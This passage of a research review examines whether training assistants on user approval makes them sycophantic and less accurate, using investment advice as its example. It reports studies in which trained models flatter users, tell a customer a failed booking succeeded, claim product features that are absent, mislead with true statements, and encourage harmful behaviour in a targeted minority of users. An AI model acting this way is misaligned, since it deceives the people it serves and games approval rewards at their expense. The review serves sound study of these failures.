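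A newer audit, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates warranted agreement from sycophancy. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement and how far each answer agreed with it, across 41,783 examples from three datasets. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected ratings in five countries to study differences in values.

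Part of this lean is harmless, because agreement is right when the user is right. The margins change with the type of claim:

| Type of claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story in which people like flattery and models learn to supply it. That seems right, because the preference for agreement depends so much on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. But the audit examined ratings without training any models on them, and the mathematics shows that a weak preference can have a strong effect. The researchers also point out a subtler risk, which is that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters have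 good reason to reward agreement, but a reward model trained on it may still learn to give agreement itself a high score.

### Sycophancy without approval training

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, so training on approval cannot be the only cause of sycophancy. They inferred that pretraining and instruction tuning had probably contributed.

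A base model might learn to agree with users from human text, where people often reply to those who share their views. Early tests gave conflicting results. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large base models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist then ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models, in *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023). With two options, the base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, or 56.7% when the prompt ended differently, only a little above chance.

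Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile such findings. They argue that counting changed answers mixes up how strongly a claim influences a model with how firmly the model held its original answer. A claim can influence a more confident model just as much without changing its answer. They therefore measured the two separately in 13 versions of open models from different stages of training, using the probabilities the models assigned to multiple-choice options.

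They found that giving weight to a claim in the prompt and dropping an answer when the user merely objects have different origins. Every base model already gave weight to such claims, and gave more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. This is partly sensible, since in most text a professor's opinion is evidence. When the user merely objected, base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training dropped them more often than its base model did, even when the two had been equally sure. This suggests that an assistant may have learned from pretraining to take the investor's opening claim seriously, and from later training to back down when she says she disagrees.

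"Later training" includes both instruction tuning and preference training, and researchers disagree about which matters more. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After instruction tuning alone, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training.

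That 92% somewhat understates the change from preference training. On the test of agreement with users' opinions, where 50% is neutral, preference training raised Tülu 3's score from 84.8% to 92.0%. Its agreement above neutral grew by about a fifth, from 34.8 to 42.0 percentage points. Instruction tuning still clearly contributed more in most of these cases.

Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity in each model that goes with agreement, and measured how strongly the training data produced it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from instruction tuning, which also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. But within the preference data, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models, so preference training favoured agreement to some degree.

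Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked OLMo 3 questions that it could answer correctly, told it that it was wrong, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. It switched 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after preference training. For the preference training, OLMo 3's developers had used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

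A model can learn to agree even if no human preferred agreement. In half of the preference data, the chosen answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on that half alone, it gave in 35% of the time, and when they swapped the chosen and rejected answers, it gave in 0.6% of the time. Almost none of the examples showed a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in. Sycophancy seems to have passed from Qwen3-32B to OLMo 3 through a faint difference spread across the whole dataset.

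The two studies tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints, so their results probably differ because their tests did. Yang and colleagues challenged answers to mathematics and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals, and OLMo 3 was already giving way 60.5% of the time after instruction tuning. Such pressure leaves less room to detect a further rise than the single objection Blank and colleagues used. Both studies found that preference training slightly reduced how often Tülu 3 gave way.

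Approval is also hard to keep out of the earlier stages. Much of the instruction-tuning data for these open models came from commercial assistants that had already been through preference training. A model can therefore inherit a habit that began with the commercial assistants' raters, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this influence.

They also found that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 percentage points during its last training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. The rise was much larger than during the preference stage. Blank and colleagues tested factual questions and found little change at that last stage. Rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will stop echoing opinions, which this kind of reward doesn't check.

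Another rival explanation is that details about the user in the conversation can make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph describing the person asking, just before a question designed to invite agreement. Unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points. Extra text was not the cause, because a description of somebody else made little difference and a long stretch of unrelated science and coding questions slightly reduced agreement. Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of vulnerability with user profiles in finance.

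Context can explain when an assistant gives in, but not why some assistants give in much more than others. The same kind of profile raised unwarranted agreement by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. That difference must come from how developers built the models, and training on approval is one of several possible causes.

Approval training can increase sycophancy, and how it does so is well understood, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that is usually made. Models can become sycophantic without approval training, and some are slightly less sycophantic after preference training than before it.

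### What is different about investment advice

Several features of investing make user approval a less reliable training signal than it is in cooking, where the user learns the same evening whether the advice was good. Direct evidence on how these features affect training is lacking, so much of what follows is inference from how approval training works.

Users rate financial advice long before they see its results. An investor who puts $40,000 into the more expensive of the two identical funds, at 1% a year instead of 0.1%, pays only about $30 more in the first month, which she will not notice among the market's ordinary movements. When she rates the answer, she can judge only whether it was clear, confident and encouraging.

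Waiting for the results would not fully solve the problem. Suppose a developer asks people to rate the advice two years later, and they prefer whichever advice made more money. If the battery maker's shares have beaten the savings account in 60% of cases, the agreeing answer again wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward gap is still 0.405 and the effect on the assistant is the same. Each comparison records only which answer won, not by how much, so an investor who lost her deposit counts no more than one who missed a small gain.

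Beliefs about investments also spread from person to person. In the invented example, training favours correcting the mistaken belief when 30% of raters share it and agreeing with it when 60% do. If a developer collects ratings while many people are excited about battery makers, training is more likely to favour agreement, and the assistant may still endorse that enthusiasm later, when acting on it has become even more dangerous.

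Most users, and many paid raters, cannot check investment advice. The closest evidence comes from the misconceptions experiment, in which Sharma and colleagues barred crowd workers from using the internet or other fact-checking tools to see how well people judge answers outside their expertise. The workers judged less well as the misconceptions got harder. An investor at home can look up a company's revenue, but she can't look up whether a confident case for its shares leaves out something important. The experiment also suggests that a correction needs a good explanation to win approval. A reward model might well score sound advice as brief as "Don't do it" below a polished argument for going ahead.

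A developer could also add a correctness reward, say one point for the right answer. Under the formula, if the investor misstates a fund's fee, the 0.405 advantage for agreeing with her becomes a 0.595 disadvantage, and at β = 0.5 the probability of agreement falls from 0.30 to 0.12. If she asks whether to buy the shares, neither reply can earn the point, so the probability still rises to 0.49. The assistant could then do better on tests built from company filings, like those that Zhao and colleagues used, while its answers about whether to buy became more flattering. In practice, what a model learns on one kind of question can carry over to others, so the difference between the two cases would be less clear.

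Training also changes an answer's probability most when it starts near one half, as it probably does when an investor asks whether to hold 60% or 80% of her savings in shares. Contested factual claims are the closest match to such questions in the preference data. Raters leaned towards the more agreeable answer on these claims in all three datasets, though only barely in Community Alignment.

Replacing reference answers with an AI judge can reintroduce training on approval through the judge's written criteria, known as a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for desirable qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. One rubric rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". This is only partly right for the investor, who is the authority on when she wants to buy a flat but not on whether the battery maker can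 fail.

They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 such rubrics, and on 20 opposite ones that penalised the same qualities. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set, 36.9% with the second and 37.9% with a neutral grader. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked qualities that seemed likely to produce it. Twenty qualities chosen at random moved agreement in both directions. But each of the 20 selected rubrics produced more unwarranted agreement than its opposite, and the gap was still growing when training stopped.

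## What happens to accuracy when models are trained on users' reactions?

No study appears to have directly compared investment advice from an assistant trained on approval with advice from a matched one trained on correctness, but two papers come close. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) trained matched models on either risky or prudent financial advice. However, it varied the advice rather than the reward, and it tested for traits such as self-interest, not whether the models' recommendations were sound. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) trained an adviser on a finance-specific reward, and the estimated gain in gross profit from its advice was 34% larger than with the starting model. This result doesn't show what effect an approval reward would have had.

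Outside finance, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) comes closest to the missing comparison. It compares two rewards for training models in question answering and programming. One was an ordinary RLHF reward, an imperfect guide to correctness. The other was given only when an answer was right or a program passed all its tests. The correctness reward made the models more accurate, but human evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, these models' explanations were generally too weak to convince the evaluators, who tended to mark themselves as unsure. The ordinary reward raised approval much more, but evaluators also accepted a larger share of wrong answers as right.

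The rest of the evidence is less direct. It comes from one well-known commercial episode and from experiments in which researchers trained models to please simulated people or to sound kind.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of an assistant that, by the company's count, 500 million people used each week. This was sensible to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

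The checks before launch missed the problem. Offline tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it, and some of the expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it counted, among other things, thumbs-up clicks, which the update had trained the model to get. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to launch based on the trial users' reactions.

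The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then the model's replies had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions as well as flattering people.

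An assistant that urges impulsive actions could encourage someone to put $40,000 into a favourite share. But OpenAI published no before-and-after figures for accuracy, on financial questions or any others, so the episode shows a change in behaviour but not a measured loss of accuracy. It's also unclear how much of the change came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though OpenAI thinks they probably amplified it.

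Neither of OpenAI's accounts lists return visits or time spent among its training rewards, which suggests that engagement influences its models mainly through A/B tests. After the rollback, the company promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results are good.

Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide to accuracy than a click made seconds after an answer, but much depends on how a company measures it. If the company measures whether people return, a daily commentary on the battery maker would still score well. Asking people months later whether the advice had helped them would be a closer measure of accuracy.

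### Satisfaction before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether later feedback helps. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the assistant could see a table of three products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger Llama model played the customer, chose a product or none, and judged the service. The researchers believe that companies that train such chatbots on user feedback, such as Amazon, collect it at this point, before customers know whether the purchase was good.

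They also calculated how well each customer had really done. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature the customer needs scores −1. Buying a product with that feature scores the lowest price available for one, divided by the price the customer paid. For example, a customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 when the cheapest one costs $800 scores 0.8.

When the models were trained on immediate ratings, user satisfaction rose while the real score fell. Llama-2-7B's real score in the shopping task ended below zero, which means its customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. It told one customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the three available were 8K, when none were.

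Liang and colleagues then delayed the rating until the simulated customer had seen a simulated outcome of her purchase. With this change, satisfaction and the real score both rose. In an online study with real people, the models trained this way also improved participants' outcomes and satisfaction. Training on shopping alone affected performance on general tests such as TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Models trained with immediate ratings did worse than their starting versions, while those trained with delayed ratings did better.

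This is strong evidence that approval and accuracy don't have to conflict. The reward was still the customer's approval, but she gave it after learning what she had bought. Such informed feedback is much harder to get for investment advice, because a share's later price is a much poorer test of the advice than a television's resolution is.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up by Liang, Hu and colleagues, looked more closely at what such models say. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for the truth. Because the study tested the models from the earlier paper, it helps to explain the first result but doesn't confirm it independently. It used 1,200 shopping scenarios, each written in three versions, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. The next table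 shows what Llama-3-8B said before and after training on immediate satisfaction.

| What the assistant's data showed | Correct statement, before | Correct statement, after | Claimed the feature was there, before | Claimed the feature was there, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature absent | 61.9% | 25.8% | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| No information | 62.3% | 9.7% | 20.9% | 84.5% |

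Across the three groups together, the share of correct statements fell from 71% to 44%, a large loss of accuracy. Accuracy rose in the first row, however, because an assistant that praises every investment is right about the good ones. On a test made up only of sound investments, the training would therefore look like an improvement.

The last row probably matters most for investors. The odds of a positive claim grew even more when the assistant had no information than when it knew the feature was missing (second row). Nobody knows whether the battery maker will keep its lead over competitors, so questions about its future are more like the case where the assistant had no information.

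The models seemed to have retained the facts. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs from the probabilities the models gave to multiple-choice options, and these beliefs changed less than the models' statements to customers did. A developer could therefore find that a model's knowledge is intact even though the assistant misreports it to customers.

Some of the damage involved no false statements. *Machine Bullshit* also counted paltering, which means saying something true in order to mislead. In one of its examples, an assistant says "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns" but doesn't mention the high risks. Checking each sentence against company filings wouldn't catch this. Paltering became much more common in the shopping task after training, and more harmful. It was associated with a real score 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower afterwards, the largest effect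 of the four kinds of misleading language in the study.

These results call for some caution. On a broader set of tasks covering 100 assistant roles, the four kinds of misleading language rose by only about 8 to 10%. An AI model did the labelling, and human raters agreed very little with one another about what counted, though the AI's label always matched theirs when at least 80% of them agreed. The satisfaction ratings came from a simulated customer, which gave the top rating to more than 80% of the trained assistant's answers.

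### Users who are easier to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used a signal much closer to the one in the GPT-4o update. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over repeated rounds of conversation and retraining. In one task, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to tell them the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip.

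Training on the approval signal produced a false statement about a checkable fact. But the researchers had chosen situations where they expected dishonesty to be rewarded, and they described one of the simulated settings as unrealistic. The experiment shows that a small model readily finds a dishonest strategy when one is available, but it didn't measure how often real users reward such a strategy or test general factual accuracy.

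Their more worrying result came from therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of simulated users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour such as drug use, while the rest preferred sensible advice. The model learned to identify the 2% from clues about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, but behaved well with everyone else. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. In the experiments where every user gave exploitable feedback, Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

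Nobody seems to have run this experiment with investors, but the same arithmetic would apply. If an assistant gave terrible advice to the 2% of users who most wanted to hear that their favourite share was safe, its average accuracy would fall by at most two percentage points, and a benchmark of neutral questions might show no fall.

### Sales, votes and clicks

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to beat a competitor at writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, who each chose between two messages, and the models trained on the messages that most of the audience preferred. El and Zou call the social media result engagement, but they measured simulated readers' choices between two posts, not return visits or time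 spent, so it is closer to approval under the definitions used here.

The next table gives results for the version that also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. False content means misrepresentation of the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two. GPT-4o checked for both by comparing the models' output with the source material.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | False content before | False content after |
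|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six rows, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. For instance, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. But the paper's most striking number, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. In the bottom row, Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate.

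The sales results are the most relevant to financial products but also the weakest. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products, so Llama's increase amounts to three or four extra misleading pitches, which could easily be chance. The abstract lists a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%.

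Real people judged the pitches only after training had ended. They compared pairs of pitches and preferred the one from the trained version of Llama in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. Fewer than 3% of that version's pitches misrepresented anything, so most of the preference probably had another cause, such as livelier writing. Because a sales pitch is supposed to persuade, the results apply more to a chatbot that a fund company might build to sell its own funds than to a general assistant that an investor asks for an opinion.

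### Does a warmer tone cost accuracy?

An assistant trained on approval may learn to sound warmer as well as to agree more. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth alone does harm in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, without training on approval. They had a model rewrite the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while aiming to keep the content, then trained five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

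On questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The abstract's "10 to 30" is well above this average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

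Retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, which suggests that warmth, rather than retraining itself, caused the warm models' extra errors. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had a weaker effect. When users stated wrong beliefs, it raised error rates by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B, according to the group's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

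*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, October 2026) disputes the explanation. The researchers rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations. They also added a control that the earlier work lacked, by training one version of each model on the original replies, with no change of tone. The table shows accuracy averaged over their three models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

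| Test | Before retraining | Original tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Shi and colleagues argue that warmth made almost no difference here, and that the models lost accuracy because they had trained on long, chatty conversations and then had to answer short factual questions. When the researchers switched to 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, warm training left Llama's scores on all three of these tests unchanged and made its replies to people seeking counselling slightly more empathetic.

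Both studies may be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and about ten times as much data as Ibrahim and colleagues, and any retraining seems to harm small models more. Llama-8b was the only model in Ibrahim and colleagues' study to lose general knowledge, which fits this pattern. They ran their cold-style control on three larger models, where retraining alone did little damage and an effect of warmth would be easier to see. The next step is to run the original-tone control on a large model and include questions that contain a wrong belief, where the earlier study found one of its biggest gaps.

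Given this disagreement, an assistant may be able to be kind and still give accurate advice. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the blanket instruction to be warm that Ibrahim and colleagues had used, and its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. Of the eight instructions they tried, one to be warm about feelings and direct about facts produced the highest trivia score.

In a preliminary run, Shi and colleagues rewarded empathy directly instead of teaching a warm style. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mainly for empathetic replies, with smaller rewards for length and quality. Empathy rose, but factual recall fell and the model more often contradicted its own beliefs under pressure. This was one run on one small model, scored by software instead of people, but it is the warmth experiment closest to training on approval.

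## Do people prefer the adviser that serves them worse?

Approval training makes advice less accurate only if people approve of the worse advice. Most of the training experiments described so far used approval from simulated users, and real investors may have different preferences. If investors can't tell good advice from bad, training on their ratings won't push accuracy either way, but if they even slightly prefer the worse advice, training can amplify that preference.

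### A cheerful adviser and a careful one

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues came closest to testing this with investment advice in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025). They recruited people at a university who were interested in investing and gave each an invented investor to play, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. An adviser built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, first asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four shares, one at a time. The participant ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had scored the same shares by how many of the investor's three preferences each met, so the rankings were judged on suitability, not later returns.

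In one part of the study, 31 participants each used two advisers that ran on the same model but were prompted to have different personalities. One was extroverted, agreeable and open, and low in conscientiousness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). The other, the "conscientious" adviser, was the reverse on all five traits. Participants didn't know about the personalities.

The next table shows how well participants' rankings matched the expert's, and how they rated each adviser from 1 to 7. The match is a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

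| | Conscientious | Extroverted | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the expert's ranking | 0.26 | 0.12 | not reported |
| Willing to use this adviser | 4.89 | 5.46 | 0.005 |
| Overall satisfaction | 5.27 | 5.58 | 0.18 |
| Content to rely on it (emotional trust) | 5.04 | 5.15 | 0.60 |
| Knows the shares well | 5.96 | 6.08 | 0.54 |
| Gave good suggestions | 5.42 | 5.54 | 0.43 |
| Understands my needs | 5.50 | 5.50 | 0.66 |
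| Provides the knowledge needed | 5.69 | 5.65 | 0.95 |

People were more willing to use the adviser whose guidance seems to have been worse. The evidence for that preference is fairly strong, since it would remain statistically significant even after a strict correction for testing seven ratings at once. The evidence for a gap in quality is much weaker. Random rankings of four shares produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.58. If participants' results varied by roughly that much, two equally good advisers would differ by 0.14 or more about a third of the time, and reliably detecting a gap of 0.14 would take about 270 people per adviser.

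Neither adviser helped much. A correlation of 0.26 is poor, since swapping two neighbouring shares in a perfect ranking of four lowers the correlation only to 0.8.

Satisfaction with the two advisers did not differ reliably, although the paper's abstract goes beyond its table and reports that users were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser and trusted it more emotionally. Emotional trust differed only among participants whose preferences both advisers had captured reasonably well (p = 0.034), and that difference would not be significant after the same correction. The samples were probably 26 people for the full comparison and 17 for the subgroup, rather than 31, because the published averages are all multiples of 1/26 and 1/17 respectively.

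The extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones. Takayanagi and colleagues read the conversations and found that it focused on an investment's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks. Seven of the 31 participants described it as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the other adviser as straightforward and analytical but less confident. People may therefore have been responding to confidence more than to warmth, but the experiment can't separate the two because it changed five traits at once.

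These advisers were not trained on people's ratings, so the experiment suggests what approval training might reward, but not how an assistant would behave after it. Willingness to use an adviser is also closer to a forecast of engagement than to approval of an answer. Satisfaction, the measure closest to a thumbs-up, showed no reliable difference.

Another 29 participants compared an adviser that used the investor's preferences with one that knew nothing about the investor. The average correlation was 0.31 with the personalised adviser and 0.11 with the other. When the personalised adviser understood most of the investor's preferences, the correlation was 0.48, a statistically significant improvement. When it misunderstood them, the correlation was −0.23, meaning participants tended to rank unsuitable shares above suitable ones.

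Participants barely noticed the difference between the two advisers. They rated the personalised one reliably higher only for providing the knowledge they needed (5.97 against 5.52). They seem to have been insensitive to quality rather than drawn to bad advice, since five of the seven ratings favoured the better adviser and one was a tie. Still, people who can't recognise bad advice can't correct it through their ratings. Powdthavee found that lay people are also worse than language models at detecting investment fraud.

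### People like to hear that they were right

The evidence that people prefer agreement is stronger outside finance. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Some test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. When readers had voted that the writer was at fault, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

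The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from that forum and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. Participants who were backed became surer they were right and less willing to apologise or put things right. They also rated the reply's quality 9–15% higher, trusted the model more and rated their likelihood of returning to it about 13% higher.

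In the imagined disputes, participants preferred worse advice, at least if the Reddit voters were right. In the third experiment, no outsider had judged the conflict, so the agreeing chatbot may sometimes have been correct. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they don't seem to have knowingly given up accuracy for comfort. Similarly, participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* rated more sycophantic advisers, both human and AI, as less manipulative. The investor with $40,000 might likewise press thumbs-up on a flattering answer because she believes it is impartial.

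Cheng and colleagues compared flattering replies only with disapproving ones. They had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Their participants may therefore have disliked criticism more than they liked flattery.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging AI assistants. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal topics, such as relationships and everyday habits, with one of these assistants or used no AI. People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was slightly weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale. Feeling understood accounted for more of this difference than any other factor the researchers reported, and greater certainty did not explain it.

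### When the decisions are economic

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a much more reassuring result. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that economists commonly study. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Half of the chatbots had an ordinary prompt, and the other half were also instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning. Most decisions carried real payments.

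The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations, and the ordinary chatbot was more sycophantic than about two-thirds of them.

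Even so, talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first leaning. Without a chat, the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, while the more sycophantic version left it almost unchanged. Yet 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

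Moving someone away from their first leaning helps only if the leaning was wrong. It would help an investor who leans towards putting her deposit into the battery maker, but not one who leans towards a savings account. The seven tasks with a correct answer provide better evidence of quality. On those tasks, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, and the more sycophantic version by between 0.04 and 0.10, depending on the statistical method. The difference between the two may be chance.

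Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a 5-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but training on them would still push an assistant away from extra sycophancy. The choice of model mattered more. People rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o and were more than 5 percentage points more likely to want it again. GPT-5.2 with the ordinary prompt was also, if anything, better at moving them away from their first leaning.

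In the tasks without a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more certain that they had chosen well. The more sycophantic one made them 0.19 standard deviations more certain, even though it swayed them less.

Five of the 30 tasks were financial. Participants divided $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund for a year, chose between money now and slightly more in a week, forecast the value of $100 in the American stock market after three years, worked out a tax bill, and said how much extra they would pay to lease a fuel-efficient car. Only the savings and shares task and the stock market forecast closely resemble the questions in this report.

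Across these five tasks, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 across all 30 tasks. The financial estimate is less certain because it is based on fewer decisions, and its 95% range runs from a narrowing of 0.32 to a widening of 0.02. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.12, so there is little sign that extra sycophancy changed financial decisions in particular.

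People who had leaned towards the higher option, such as more money in the fund, came down by 0.17 standard deviations after talking to the ordinary chatbot and by 0.19 after the more sycophantic one, while people who had leaned the other way barely moved. Five mixed tasks can't establish that this pattern holds for shares, but if it does, even a flattering assistant may slightly restrain an enthusiastic investor.

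Two published conversations about the fund show how mild this kind of sycophancy can be. In one, the participant leaned towards savings. The ordinary chatbot praised the value of peace of mind, suggested putting 20% in the fund and said that shares usually do better over longer periods. The participant put in $200. In the other, the participant leaned towards the fund, and the more sycophantic chatbot praised their willingness to take risks, but suggested an even split when asked about a bad market. That participant put in $650. Neither chatbot gave advice as reckless as putting everything into one share, which the task didn't allow.

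### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies compare different pairs of assistants. Cheng and colleagues compared one that took the user's side with one that took the other side. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary, moderately sycophantic assistant with a more sycophantic one, and did not test one less sycophantic than the ordinary one. Both results could be true if people like some validation but not too much, which is how Conlon and Schwardmann interpret their own finding.

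*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) supports this interpretation because it tested assistants both less and more sycophantic than an ordinary one. Participants talked to an objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic assistant. The ordinary assistant had the highest average scores out of five for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the objective one. The strongly sycophantic assistant scored highest on respect, at 4.47, compared with 3.66 for the objective one. Conversations were about equally long with all four, so sycophancy did not increase engagement within a discussion.

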